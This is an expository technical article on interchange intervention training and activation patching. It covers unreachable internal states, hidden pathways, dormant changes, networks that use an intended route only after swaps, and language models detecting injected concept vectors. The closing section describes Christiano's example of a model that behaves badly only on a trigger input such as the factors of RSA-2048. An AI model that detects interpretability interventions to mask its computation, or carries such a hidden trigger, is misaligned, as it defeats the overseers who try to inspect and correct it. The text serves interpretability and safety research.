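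Many language models read text as tokens, chunks that often contain several letters, so they have no direct access to spelling. In *Inducing Character-level Structure in Subword-based Language Models with Type-level Interchange Intervention Training*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2022) tried to teach T5-small, a small model of this kind, which letters its tokens contain. Their causal model has one variable per letter, and the alignment assigns each variable 16 numbers of the token's vector. They used typed swaps, so a letter could replace another in any position. If the task is to write "abc" backwards and the "d" of "def" replaces the "c", the label is "dba".

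The table shows the percentage of fully correct outputs for three versions of T5-small: one with IIT, one without IIT, and one without IIT that receives its input as single letters.

| Task | Tokens | Tokens and IIT | Single letters as input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversing, unseen tokens | 0.25 | 28.01 | 17.94 |
| Unscrambling words, unseen tokens | 2.91 | 72.63 | 72.96 |
| Correcting single words, unseen tokens | 63.21 | 63.91 | 82.08 |
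| Finding hidden words, unseen tokens | 24.07 | 61.27 | 85.74 |
| Correcting spelling where context decides | 36.59 | 46.55 | 45.26 |
| Finding overlapping words from reworded clues | 64.13 | 64.82 | 51.11 |

The largest gain from IIT in the table is in unscrambling, although giving the model single letters worked equally well. The evidence for IIT is stronger in the last two rows, where the meaning of words matters as well as their spelling. On those tasks, the IIT model did best of those that Huang and colleagues trained, but only narrowly.

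Huang and colleagues also intervened at test time to get the scores on unseen tokens. They gave the model familiar tokens in place of the unseen one, then overwrote the slots for the letters with an average vector for each letter, computed from 2,000 training examples. Nothing guarantees that any input produces this combination of averages. The finished system here therefore depends on how the model behaves after an intervention, and the jump from 2.91% to 72.63% doesn't measure how much IIT improves ordinary runs. The row on spelling in context does measure this, and it shows a gain of about 10 percentage points.

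### Predicting blood glucose

*Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks Applied to Glucose Prediction* used a simulator of type 1 diabetes, based on existing medical knowledge, as its causal model. The network has 13 modules, one for each variable of the simulator, such as the amount of glucose in the blood plasma. It predicts blood glucose between 30 minutes and two hours after breakfast. All the patients were simulated, with 200 used for training and validation and 30 others for the test.

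Thirty minutes after the meal, the mean squared error was 255.60 with IIT and 301.47 without it, averaged over ten runs. These figures correspond to typical errors of about 16.0 and 17.4 mg/dL. The paper's text reports reductions of 16 and 23 mg/dL at 30 and 45 minutes, but those numbers match the remaining errors, not the differences between the methods. Errors were also lower with IIT at the other three times. However, the ranges of results overlapped, and the study had too little data to test for statistical significance.

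To fit the simulator to the network, the researchers had removed the terms for feedback between some of its variables. When they used the full simulator, IIT no longer helped consistently across four network designs. In one design, the mean squared error at 60 minutes rose from 976.58 to 1,284.24. IIT can only impose the causal model it is given, and the researchers warn that a mistaken model would shape the network just as a correct one does.

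According to the study's abstract, such methods have had limited use on real-world problems, and the study's use of simulated patients does little to change that. Since 2022, researchers have also used this training to build small test networks with a known structure, as in INTERPBENCH.

### Large language models

The networks in these experiments have at most about 125 million parameters, while large language models have billions. Little published work from 2025 and 2026 seems to retrain a large language model's own weights on counterfactual labels. Research on these models often uses swaps, but mostly to train or fit a separate tool while the model itself stays unchanged.

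*Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (2025) uses 10,000 pairs of inputs to locate variables in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, then uses them to predict whether the model's answers are correct. *Non-linear Interventions on Large Language Models* (2026) trains a function that converts a model's internal state into new coordinates, swaps some of them, and converts the result back.

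*Programmable Semantic Interventions* trains a tool to find the part of a model's state that carries a variable, such as the position of the right answer in a multiple-choice question. Copying that part from a question with numbered options into one with the original labels changed the model's answer as intended in 92.4% to 95.8% of pairs of questions. Copying in the opposite direction worked in only 45.3% to 49.3%, although the model answered 95.0% of the numbered questions correctly.

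A likely obstacle to using IIT at this scale is that it needs a causal model of the task. Someone can write one for pointing at digits or reversing a word, but nobody has one for most of what people use large language models to do.

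## When does an intervention create a state no input can produce?

In the network for "and", 24 of the 32 swaps end in a state that no input can produce. The four inputs give V₁ four different values (0, 0.05, 0.45 and 0.50) and V₂ four different values (0, 0.05, 0.50 and 0.55). A swap can pair any value of V₁ with any value of V₂, which makes 16 possible hidden states, but the inputs produce only four of them. Each of the 16 states results from two swaps, one that copies V₁ and one that copies V₂.

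Only eight swaps end in a natural state, and in all eight the base and the source are the same input, so nothing changes. The other 24 end in the 12 unreachable states, with two swaps producing each state. All six failures from before training are among these 24, and they occur in the states (0.45, 0.50), (0.50, 0.50) and (0.45, 0.55). The natural states couldn't cause failures because the network already gave the right answer to all four inputs. But unreachable states don't always cause failures either, since the network gave the counterfactual label on nine of the 12 before training.

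### The permitted inputs

Whether a state is unreachable depends on what counts as an input. For the state (0.45, 0.50), an input would have to satisfy

0.45x₁ + 0.05x₂ = 0.45

0.05x₁ + 0.5x₂ = 0.5

The solution is x₁ ≈ 0.899 and x₂ ≈ 0.910, so the state used as the training example is reachable if fractional inputs are allowed.

| Permitted values of x₁ and x₂ | Reachable states among the 16 |
|---|---|
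| 0 and 1 only | 4 |
| Any number from 0 to 1 | 6 |
| Any real number | 16 |

The two states that fractions add are (0.45, 0.50) and (0.05, 0.05). The other ten need an input slightly below 0 or above 1.

Allowing a wider range of inputs does not always make a state reachable. In the three-digit adder, the swap produced the hidden state (9, 6, 3), but every input gives h₂ = h₁ + h₃, even when x, y and z can be fractions or negative numbers. The adder's three hidden neurons hold only two independent quantities, so no input can produce most combinations of three values.

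### What a swap breaks

Neurons in the same layer compute their values from the same input, so the value of one often restricts the value of another. In the network for "and", V₁ is 0.45 only when V₂ is 0.05. A swap takes the two values from different inputs and breaks this dependence.

The problem would not arise without the dependence. If V₁ were 0.5x₁ and V₂ were 0.5x₂, copying V₁ from the source into the base would give the state that the network produces on the source's x₁ and the base's x₂. All four combinations of x₁ and x₂ are permitted, so every swap would produce a natural state.

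Copying a whole layer is also safe, because the run then continues as the source's run would have. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, call such a place a complete cut, meaning the output depends on the input only through the states there. Copying everything at a complete cut changes the output exactly as much as replacing the input. But it doesn't show which part of the layer holds which variable, so researchers who want to know that have to copy only some of it.

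Grant and colleagues prove that partial copying leaves the natural states for most shapes those states could form. Suppose that a layer has two neurons and that its natural states fill a disc with center c and radius r. The source state is c + u and the base state is c + v, where neither u nor v is longer than r. Copying the first neuron gives

h_new = c + (u₁, v₂)

which lies at a distance of √(u₁² + v₂²) from the center. Now take u = (r, 0) and v = (0, r). Both states are on the edge of the disc, but the new state is at a distance of √(r² + r²) = r√2, about 1.41 times the radius, and therefore outside it.

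No swap can go further than this, since neither u₁ nor v₂ can exceed r in absolute value. If base and source are exchanged, the same pair ends at the center of the disc. If the natural states fill the disc evenly, about 9.5% of random swaps end outside it. A handful of swaps may therefore all stay inside the disc, though an exhaustive set must include some that leave it.

The general theorem is that swapping neuron values between states in a set never produces a state outside it if and only if the set contains every combination of the values its neurons take. If the set contains every combination, any swap produces another of them. Conversely, if no swap leaves the set, any combination can be built inside it by starting from a state with the right first value, copying in the second value from a state that has it, and so on.

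If the set is also convex, meaning that it contains the straight line between any two of its points, it has to be a box with sides parallel to the axes. Such boxes are the only exception among convex sets, though the main text of the paper presents them as the only exception overall. The network with V₁ = 0.5x₁ and V₂ = 0.5x₂ is a non-convex exception, because its natural states are four separate points and swaps never produce a state outside those four.

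If the states that inputs produce form a tilted box, swapping single neurons can give a state outside the box, but swapping along the box's sides avoids this. In the earlier example with the input rotated by 20 degrees, copying one neuron gave the state (0.60, 0.94), which none of the four inputs produces, while copying in rotated coordinates gave the natural state for (1, 1). No rotation helps with a disc, because it looks the same from every angle.

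### Measured divergence

Grant and colleagues also measured how far intervened states lie from natural ones in language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They examined three methods.

- Mean-difference patching adds a fixed vector to an activation, the difference between the average activations in two conditions. The test used 100 contexts and four word positions at each layer of Llama-3-8B-Instruct.
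- A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that rebuilds an activation from a small number of learned features. The rebuilt version then replaces the original. The test used 2,000 activations from layer 25 of the same model.
- Boundless DAS is the version of DAS that Wu and colleagues applied to the price task in Alpaca, and it also learns how many directions to copy. The test used 1,000 swapped states.

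The main measure was the earth mover's distance, which matches each intervened state with a natural one to minimize the total distance, then takes the average. If the natural states were 0 and 1 and the intervened states 0.2 and 1.4, the best matching would give distances of 0.2 and 0.4, which average 0.3.

Two samples of natural states also differ a little, so the distance needs a baseline. For every intervened state, Grant and colleagues took a natural state that the intervention was meant to imitate, and measured how far these natural states were, as a set, from the natural sample. All three methods produced states that were farther from the natural sample than this baseline. The researchers add that this does not make the methods or their conclusions wrong.

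Outputs can become strange in such regions. *Manifold Steering* compared two ways of moving a model's internal state from one concept to another, using questions such as "Which day comes four days after Monday?"

*Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) found that moving a model's internal state along a path through natural states made the output pass through neighboring concepts in order. Moving it in a straight line between the same two points took it far from the natural states, and probability jumped between concepts that are not neighbors. Near the middle of the line, unrelated words sometimes became more likely than any of the concepts.

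### Distance from a sample

A large distance from the sampled states does not prove that a state is unreachable, because a reachable state can lie farther from them than an unreachable one. Suppose a researcher samples the adder's states using only digits from 0 to 5. The state (18, 27, 9), which the permitted input (9, 9, 9) produces, lies about 15.0 from the nearest sampled state. The unreachable state (9, 6, 3) lies about 3.5 from the nearest sampled state, (7, 8, 1).

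Proving that no input can produce a state requires either a complete search through the inputs or an argument about the network, such as one based on the equation h₂ = h₁ + h₃. Grant and colleagues call an intervened state divergent if it lies outside the states that inputs of the intended class produce, so a divergent state can still be reachable if an input of another class produces it.

### What text can reach in a language model

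A language model has far too many possible inputs to search completely, but they are separate items that one could list, like the four inputs of the network for "and". *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) notes that this is true even without a limit on length, because there are finitely many texts of each length. The internal states that text can produce are therefore isolated points in a continuous space.

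*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that different texts almost surely lead to different internal states in a transformer, the architecture behind current language models. Exceptions have probability zero when the initial weights are random. The researchers found none in billions of tests on six models, and built an algorithm that recovers the exact text from the internal states.

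Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026), in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, used this result to study steering, which adds a fixed vector to the internal state at every position in the text. They prove that the resulting state almost surely matches no state a prompt can produce. The proof covers random vectors and differences between average activations. Someone could choose a vector that forces a match at one position, but it would almost surely fail to produce a match at the next.

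They also tried to recover prompts from steered states in three models with about 0.5 to 1 billion parameters. The recovery algorithm tries every token in the vocabulary at the first position until one gives the right state, then moves to the next position. It recovered the original prompts from natural states, but on steered states it failed at the first token every time. When they accepted the nearest token instead, they mostly got the original prompt back, and running the model on that prompt produced the model's unsteered behavior.

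The theorem is less informative than it may sound, because even a tiny random change to a state would almost surely make it unreachable, and such a change might have no noticeable effect. The theorem also treats activations as exact real numbers, whereas computers round them. Mishra and colleagues leave near matches and the theory of rounded activations to later research, though their recovery attempts also failed in a model with heavily rounded weights.

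Their proof is about added vectors, but the result of Nikolaou and colleagues suggests that many swaps also create states no input can produce. Suppose a researcher copies the whole state at one position from a source text into a base text. The copied state identifies the source text up to that position, while the states at earlier positions still identify the base text. If the two texts differ at an earlier position, no single text can produce this combination. The argument doesn't directly cover swaps of only a few directions within a state.

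With other permitted inputs, the answer reverses. Jiang and Haghtalab (2025), in *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks*, show that a common building block of transformers can produce any output vector if its input may be any vector. The block computes

g(x) = f(LN(x)) + x

where LN, layer normalization, rescales x to a standard size and f is any continuous function. Because LN keeps its output within bounds, f(LN(x)) cannot be longer than some number M, however large x is. Producing a target y requires an x for which x = y − f(LN(x)). The right-hand side always lies within a distance M of y, so it maps the ball of radius M around y into itself. By Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, a continuous map from a ball into itself leaves at least one point where it is, and that point is the required x. (Software adds a small constant to LN, which keeps it continuous everywhere.)

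Jiang and Haghtalab conclude that GPT-style transformers can produce any output from some continuous input. This is compatible with the result on steering because text supplies only the vectors of tokens in the vocabulary. However, simple two-layer networks and ordinary attention layers, without the residual connection and normalization, can have outputs that no input produces.

### Harmless divergence

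Since nearly every edit to a language model's state makes it unreachable by text, the more useful question is what the rest of the network does with the edited state. Sometimes the next layer cannot register the difference at all. In slides about their paper, Grant and colleagues use a layer with two neurons whose values the next layer combines as

h₁ − h₂  and  2h₁ − 2h₂

Adding 1 to both neurons changes neither result. For example, the states (3, 1) and (4, 2) both give 2 and 4. The vector (1, 1) is in the null-space of the weights, the set of changes that the weights map to zero. If an intervention moves a state off the natural distribution only in such a direction, all later computation stays the same.

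The same idea applies to everything that follows a layer. Write ψ for the rest of the network and X for a set of states. A change v is in the behavioral null-space if

ψ(x + v) = ψ(x)  for all x in X

In the adder that outputs h₁ + h₃, any change to h₂ alone is of this kind.

Grant and colleagues give another harmless case. Suppose that two values in a network always rise and fall together, so that natural states include (2, 2) and (8, 8), and that the later layers use only the sign of the second value. Copying the second value from the first state into the second state gives (8, 2). No input produces this pair, but the output stays the same because 2 and 8 are both positive.

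Whether an intervention is harmless depends on what the researcher wants to claim. In the example with two neurons, adding 1 to both doesn't change the sums but does change the individual products that make them up, so it could mislead someone studying a single weight. The slides also distinguish between claiming to have found "a" pathway that does something and claiming to have found "the" pathway. An intervention that produces the right output through an unnatural route may support the first claim but does not support the second.

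### A hidden pathway that changes the answer

Grant and colleagues call divergence pernicious when it undermines the claim that an experiment is meant to support. Their main example is a small circuit that receives four numbers, h₁ to h₄, and computes three units:

g₁ = ReLU(0.75h₁ + 0.25h₂ + 0.5h₄ − 0.5)

g₂ = ReLU(h₂ − 0.5)

g₃ = ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄)

ReLU replaces negative numbers with 0. The circuit assigns class A if g₁ + g₂ + g₃ is above 0, and class B otherwise. Each class has two natural states.

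The intervention is mean-difference patching from B to A. The average of the A states is (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0) and the average of the B states is (0, 0, 1, 0.5), so the vector to add is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5).

| State | h₁ to h₄ | g₁ | g₂ | g₃ | Sum | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, case 1 | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | A |
| A, case 2 | (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | A |
| B, case 1 | (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |
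| B, case 2 | (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |
| B, case 1, patched | (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | A |
| B, case 2, patched | (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | A |

The patch changes the output for both B states to class A, so the experiment succeeds completely if judged by outputs alone. In case 1, however, the answer comes entirely from g₃, a unit that is 0 on all four natural states. This unit is a hidden pathway, so the result doesn't show how the circuit normally recognizes class A. In case 2 the patched state again matches no natural state, but the answer comes from g₁, which the circuit also uses for natural A states.

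Grant and colleagues report that moving the patched state to the nearest point in the convex hull of the A states, here the line between them, removes the change of class. They take this to confirm that divergence caused the effect. But a point between natural states need not be natural itself. In both cases the nearest point is (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), the average of the A states, and its sum is 0, so the circuit assigns it to class B. The correction would therefore also undo the success in case 2, which never used the hidden pathway.

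### Parts that normally cancel

A swap can also mislead without activating a silent unit. In an example from the same paper's appendix, the output is

y = h₁ − h₂ + 0.5h₃ + 0.5h₄

and only its sign matters. On natural states h₁ and h₂ are always equal, so they cancel and the answer depends on h₃ and h₄. The base state (1, 1, 1, 1) gives y = 1, and the source state (3, 3, −1, −1) gives y = −1. Copying only h₂ produces (1, 3, 1, 1), for which y is −1. The output now has the source's sign, which looks like evidence that h₂ carries the answer, although it normally makes no difference. Grant and colleagues consider exact cancellation unlikely in practical networks.

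Partial cancellation seems to be common. Tanyel and Ayvaz studied the last state before a language model's output, where copying the whole state has exactly the same effect as replacing the input. On a task about positive and negative film reviews, copying only the part of the state along a single direction found by DAS in Qwen2.5-0.5B changed the answer 3.0 times as much as copying the whole state. Across six small models, this ratio ranged from 2.0 to 4.8.

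A part can have a larger effect than the whole if other parts have the opposite effect, because the effects of perpendicular parts add up, to a first approximation, to the effect of the whole. If the whole has an effect of about 1.0 and one direction contributes 3.0, the remaining directions must contribute about −2.0. Copying only the first direction leaves out their opposing effect. Only a normalization step and the output weights follow at this point, so the swap can't activate any later neurons. Most of the excess disappeared when Tanyel and Ayvaz trained DAS to match the effect of replacing the input instead of rewarding it for larger effects.

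### A change that appears only in another context

An intervention can also leave a change in the network that has no effect until something else in the input is different. Grant and colleagues call this a dormant behavioral change. To illustrate it, they add a third class, C, to the ReLU circuit, along with a number k that depends on the context. The class with the highest score wins, and ties go to the earlier letter:

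Score for A = g₁ + g₂ + 0.5g₃

Score for B = 0.25

Score for C = g₃ + k − 1

| State | Score for A | Score for B | C wins when k is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, case 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1.25 |
| A, case 2 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 1.5 |
| B, either case | 0 | 0.25 | 1.25 |
| B, case 1, patched | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| B, case 2, patched | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1.25 |

A researcher who tests the patch only in contexts where k is below 0.75 sees class A every time. If k is 1, the first patched state gives class C, which no natural state gives in that context. The hidden unit g₃ already contributes 0.5 to the score for C, so a smaller k is enough to produce C.

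Natural states give class C only when k is above 1.25, because the score for C must exceed B's constant score of 0.25. The paper correctly states that natural states do not give C while k is below 1, but 1 is only the point where the score for C rises above 0. The patched state therefore gives a C that no natural state gives when k is between 0.75 and 1.25, a range twice as wide as the one in the paper.

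Nobody can test every context, so Grant and colleagues ask researchers to report how much divergence an intervention introduces and to check whether its effect changes with the context. They also propose an extra training term, the counterfactual latent loss, that pulls intervened states toward natural ones.

### Responses since the paper

Grant and colleagues presented the paper as a talk at the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2026, and some later work follows its advice. *Reading the Gate, Not the Interference* (2026), a study of models made by merging other models, reports that its interventions moved the internal state by 1.5% to 3.6% of its length at an early layer and by 5.3% to 14.3% at a late one. The shift was at most 0.13 times the natural variation between prompts at the early layer and at most 0.60 times at the late one. According to the study, unchanged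 behavior alone cannot rule out dormant changes.

*reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying the models that score answers during training, automates the distinction between harmless and pernicious states. It flags a state if its Mahalanobis distance (distance from the average, relative to the natural spread in each direction) is above 2. It then classifies the flagged state as pernicious if patching it has at least 10% of the original effect, and as harmless otherwise.

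This rule is probably too crude. For normally distributed states with 100 dimensions, a typical natural state has a Mahalanobis distance of about 10, so the library would flag nearly everything. The size of the effect is also weak evidence about its cause. In the ReLU circuit, both patched B states change class, but only one does so through a hidden pathway. The rule would also count a dormant change as harmless, because it has no visible effect in the tested context.

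### Hidden pathways in language models

Small circuits show that hidden pathways are possible, but they don't show that such pathways are common. Liu and Chen planted hidden pathways in four language models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters. In the simplest version, they added a unit that activates only above a threshold higher than any value the benchmark prompts produce. The unit therefore stays at 0 on those prompts, but an intervention can activate it. Switching the unit off again shows whether a successful intervention depended on it.

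Liu and Chen tested whether distance from natural states could identify the successes that depended on a planted pathway. They used two tasks, choosing "is" or "are" to match a noun and choosing "he" or "she". On the pronoun task, the distance to the nearest natural state scored between 0.21 and 0.46, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. Scores below 0.5 mean that successes through planted pathways tended to be closer to natural states than genuine successes were. Liu and Chen suggest that a small push is enough when a planted pathway helps, while genuine successes often need a larger one.

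Training a method to find successful interventions made the problem worse. DAS is trained only to produce the right output, so it uses whichever route does that most easily. When Liu and Chen ran it on models with planted pathways, 81% to 100% of its successes on the pronoun task depended mostly on the planted pathway for three of the four pathway types. For the same three types, the share was at most 7% on the verb task in GPT-2, the smallest model, perhaps because the model's own signal was easier to find.

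The results were more reassuring in models without planted pathways. Liu and Chen forced later neurons back into the range they have on natural inputs and checked whether the decision lost more than its usual margin. For standard interventions, it did so in at most 0.8% of successes. The exception was a version of DAS on Qwen2.5-7B that excluded the model's main directions. When it excluded one or four of them, 30% to 32% of its successes on the verb task and 12% to 14% on the pronoun task depended on neurons outside their natural range. Because there was no planted pathway to switch off, Liu and Chen could not confirm that these successes used hidden pathways.

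The test also misses most states in which every neuron stays within its natural range and only the combination is unnatural. When Liu and Chen tried it on planted pathways, it caught at most 2.6% of these cases, compared with 80% to 94% of those in which single neurons left their natural range. The state (0.45, 0.50) in the network for "and" is also unnatural only as a combination.

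## How can training on unreachable states change behaviour on real inputs?

A network uses the same weights for every state, whether or not an input can produce it. When training adjusts the weights to change the output for an unreachable state, it usually changes the outputs for real inputs as well. In the network for "and", the one training step used the state (0.45, 0.50), which none of the four inputs produces. These are the effects on the four inputs, and on one input with fractional values:

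| Input (x₁, x₂) | Score before | Score after | Probability of "true" before | Probability of "true" after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | −1.000 | −0.949 | 26.9% | 27.9% |
| (1, 0) | −0.500 | −0.385 | 37.8% | 40.5% |
| (0, 1) | −0.450 | −0.332 | 38.9% | 41.8% |
| (1, 1) | 0.050 | 0.232 | 51.2% | 55.8% |
| (0.8, 0.9) | −0.105 | 0.057 | 47.4% | 51.4% |

The network still answers the first four correctly, but it is more confident about (1, 1) and less about the other three. Its ordinary cross-entropy loss, summed over the four inputs, rose from 1.949 to 1.971. By that measure, the step that made its IIA perfect also made it slightly worse at its task. In their larger experiments, Geiger and colleagues add the ordinary loss to the loss on swaps, which would counteract this.

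### Where the side effect comes from

A short calculation predicts how much a training step on a swap changes the score for any input x. For each parameter i, let gᵢ be the amount by which the score rises per unit of increase in that parameter. To a first approximation,

change in score on x ≈ 0.05125 × Σ over i of gᵢ(swap) × gᵢ(x)

where 0.05125 is the learning rate times the shortfall in probability on the swap.

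The values of gᵢ, in the same order as the table of updates, are 1, 0, 0, 1, 0.45, 0.50, 1 for the swap and 1, 1, 1, 1, 0.50, 0.55, 1 for the input (1, 1). The products add up to 3.5, so the predicted change is 0.179, and the actual change was 0.182. On (0, 0) only the constant affects the score, so the predicted change is 0.051.

The side effect disappears if the products sum to zero, for example because no parameter affects both the output on the swap and the output on x. That cannot happen here, because the constant affects every output. A hidden pathway can meet the condition, since if a ReLU unit's input is well below zero on every natural state, small changes to the unit's weights don't change any ordinary output. Training on unreachable states can therefore change ordinary behavior noticeably or not at all, depending on which weights it changes.

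### A correction or an error?

The output for the input (0.8, 0.9) changed from "false" to "true", although no training example included that input. This counts as a change on a real input only if fractions are permitted, but some fractions would make the training state (0.45, 0.50) reachable. If inputs have one decimal place, as readings from a simple sensor might, the state remains unreachable because the inputs that produce it need more decimals.

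There are 121 such inputs. Before the update, the network answered "true" only on (1, 1). Afterwards, it answered "true" on (1, 1) and 11 others. Whether these 11 changes are improvements depends on what a reading such as 0.8 means. If any reading above 0.5 stands for "true", 25 inputs should give "true", and all 11 changes are corrections. If a reading below 1 means that the signal is absent or faulty, all 11 are errors.

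The four labeled inputs fit both interpretations. The causal model doesn't help either, because its variables have no value for 0.8.

In effect, the swap labeled an input that nobody had labeled, since the causal model was written for zeros and ones. The input (0.9, 0.9) produces the state (0.45, 0.495), which is almost the same as the state from the swap. Training the network to answer "true" on the swapped state was therefore close to training it to answer "true" on (0.9, 0.9).

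### A network with two routes

Training on swapped states also changes how the network processes ordinary ones, because it uses the same weights for both. A more serious worry is that too little of this effect may carry over, so that the network computes in the intended way only after a swap.

1. On the training inputs, a shortcut gives the right answers.
2. After a swap, the shortcut often gives the wrong answer, so IIT rewards use of the intended variable.
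3. Swapped states can differ from natural ones in ways that later layers can detect.
4. A network that uses the intended variable only in states that look swapped, and the shortcut everywhere else, can therefore reach zero loss.
5. A new input produces a natural state, so the network uses the shortcut on it, even where the shortcut is wrong.

A version of the three-digit adder shows that such a network is possible. Suppose that in every training input the third digit repeats the first, as in (1, 2, 1). The sum is then also 2x + y, a shortcut that never looks at the third digit. Let the hidden neurons be

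h₁ = x + y,  h₂ = 2x + y,  h₃ = z,  h₄ = x + y

with S₁ aligned with h₁ and the other three neurons unaligned. The network outputs h₂ if h₁ and h₄ are equal, and h₁ + h₃ if they differ. For whole digits, a few ReLU units can compute this rule exactly:

m = min(|h₁ − h₄|, 1)

output = ReLU(h₂ − 30m) + ReLU(h₁ + h₃ − 30(1 − m))

No sum exceeds 27, so subtracting 30 switches a route off.

| Run | h₁ | h₂ | h₃ | h₄ | Output | Intended output |
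|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training input (1, 2, 1) | 3 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| The same, with h₁ copied from (4, 5, 4) | 9 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 10 | 10 |
| New input (1, 2, 5) | 3 | 4 | 5 | 3 | 4 | 8 |

This network gets all 100 training inputs right, and all 10,000 swaps of S₁ between them. On the full set of 1,000 inputs, it is right only for the 10% where the third digit repeats the first. Yet its IIA for S₁ on the full set is 94.0%. This is because most swaps bring in a different partial sum, which switches the network to the intended route, and IIA includes an ordinary run only when the base and source are the same input.

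The example depends on h₄, the second copy of the partial sum. Without h₄, the network could still detect a swap by checking whether h₂ differs from h₁ + h₃. But they also differ on the new input (1, 2, 5), where h₂ is 4 and h₁ + h₃ is 8, so the network would switch to the intended route and answer correctly. The worry applies only if the network has a signal that separates swapped states from all real ones, including those where the shortcut fails. Such signals may be common in larger networks. In the grid task, for instance, the network could in principle compare the copied distance with the base's grid.

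### Two replies

One reply is that a single rule is simpler than two. The adder that outputs h₁ + h₃ needs two hidden neurons, while the adder with two routes needs four, plus a comparison and a switch. If training tends to find simpler solutions, the trained network should use the intended variable everywhere.

This makes the two-route network less likely but doesn't rule it out. How much less likely depends on where training starts. If the network already relies on a shortcut, keeping it requires no further change. Training then has to either replace the shortcut or add a second route beside it, and replacing it isn't obviously the smaller change.

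The other reply is to test the network on inputs where the shortcut and the intended variable disagree. A two-route network, which uses the intended variables only after swaps, would fail on these inputs, while one that always uses them would succeed. The MNIST-PVR test consists of such inputs, and typed IIT got most of them right where standard training failed. This is good evidence against two routes in that network. It is weaker evidence about IIT in general, because the swapped states in that experiment were probably close to natural ones and hard for the network to tell apart from them.

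The grid task is a harder case, because IIT alone failed on almost all routes to south-west targets. Although this appears to fit the argument's prediction, the network looks more like one that never learned to handle those routes at all than a two-route network. A two-route network should combine low accuracy with high IIA, as the adder does, but IIA on the same test was only 5.24%. Accuracy and IIA were within 4 percentage points of each other for yellow squares and small cylinders, and IIA was lower than accuracy on long routes. The comparison isn't conclusive, since swaps between test inputs may also produce states unlike the swapped states in training.

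### Can a language model tell that its state has changed?

Recent experiments on language models give some support to the third step of the argument, that a network can detect a swapped state. In these experiments, researchers use concept injection, which means they steer a model with a vector for some concept and ask the model whether it notices anything. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, made a vector for "all caps" by recording a model's activations on text in capitals and subtracting its activations on a control text.

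Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the best-performing Claude models in the study, detected and correctly named the injected concept in about 20% of trials at the most favorable layer and strength. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) reports a false-alarm rate of about 0% for them. In Lindsey's example, the model reported the injection before it had written anything from which it could have inferred the concept. He stresses that the ability is highly unreliable and still fails most of the time.

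A model's answer may also understate what its later layers can detect. *Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues, 2026) injected concepts into the earlier context of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. By default, the model answered that nothing had happened, but when the researchers translated its intermediate states into words, they found clear signs of detection, which faded in the last layers. Giving the model a document arguing that AI introspection is possible raised its sensitivity from 0.3% to 39.9%, with only 0.6% more false positives. A signal in the middle layers would be enough for a two-route network, even if the model never reports it.

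Training makes models far more reliable at detecting injected vectors. In *Steering Awareness*, Rivera and Africa (2025) fine-tuned seven models to report injected vectors, using 500 concepts, and tested them on 121 others. The best model, Qwen 2.5 32B, detected 95.5% of injections, up from 7.9% before training. The weakest, Llama 3 8B, detected 43.3%. None of the seven gave a false alarm on clean inputs.

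The detector may not need much new machinery. In Gemma 2 9B, the changes caused by different concepts turned toward a shared direction as they passed through the later layers. A single linear formula with a constant predicted the result fairly well, and a similar formula worked almost as well in the model before fine-tuning. Rivera and Africa conclude that fine-tuning probably redirected an existing computation. If so, the appeal to simplicity is weaker for language models, because the detector adds little complexity.

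Their detector is narrow, however. Among vectors of equal size, it caught at least 64% of those that pointed in roughly the same direction as the training vectors, and between 0% and 9% of the rest. The researchers think the models learned to recognize certain directions rather than unusual states in general. Part of the reason may be that the training data also included random vectors, apparently as cases to reject.

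The fine-tuned models also did not use what they detected to protect their answers. When the researchers injected vectors that favored a wrong answer, Gemma gave that answer in 39.6% of trials after fine-tuning, up from 14.1% before. But this fine-tuning rewarded only reports, whereas IIT rewards the right output after an intervention, and so rewards using any signal that helps produce it.

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* notes a concern that shallow artifacts might explain such results. One proposed explanation is that the input text is unusual for the model given the injected concept, and the model infers that something is wrong. Such an artifact would matter a great deal for claims about introspection, but a shortcut could rely on a shallow artifact as easily as on anything deeper.

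None of these studies used interchange interventions, and values copied from a real run may leave fewer traces than an added vector. Rivera and Africa give a formula for how detectable a change is. For a vector v added with strength α, the ratio of signal to noise is

SNR = α √( vᵀ Σ⁻¹ v )

where Σ describes how natural states vary. A change is easy to detect if it goes in a direction in which natural states hardly differ. In the two-route adder, h₁ − h₄ is 0 on every real input, so any swap that changes h₁ is detectable with certainty. A swap that stays within the ordinary variation in every direction would be much harder to detect.

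### The case for training on states that inputs cannot reach

Some safety researchers want to train on states beyond those that known inputs produce. They worry that a model could behave well on every input its developers try but badly on one they never thought of. The usual remedy is adversarial training, in which developers search for inputs that cause bad behavior and train the model on them, but this fails for any input that nobody can produce.

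*Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* (Hubinger, 2019) gives an example from Paul Christiano, who proposed the approach. A model might behave badly only when its input contains the factors of RSA-2048, a very large published number whose factors nobody knows. No search during training would find such an input, but someone might publish the factors after the model is in use.

Christiano's solution is to make the adversary's job easier. Instead of a complete input, the adversary only has to produce a description of a situation, which he calls a pseudo-input. "The input contains the factors of RSA-2048" would do. Two conditions have to hold:

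- It should be easy for the adversary to find a pseudo-input on which the model behaves unacceptably, if one exists.
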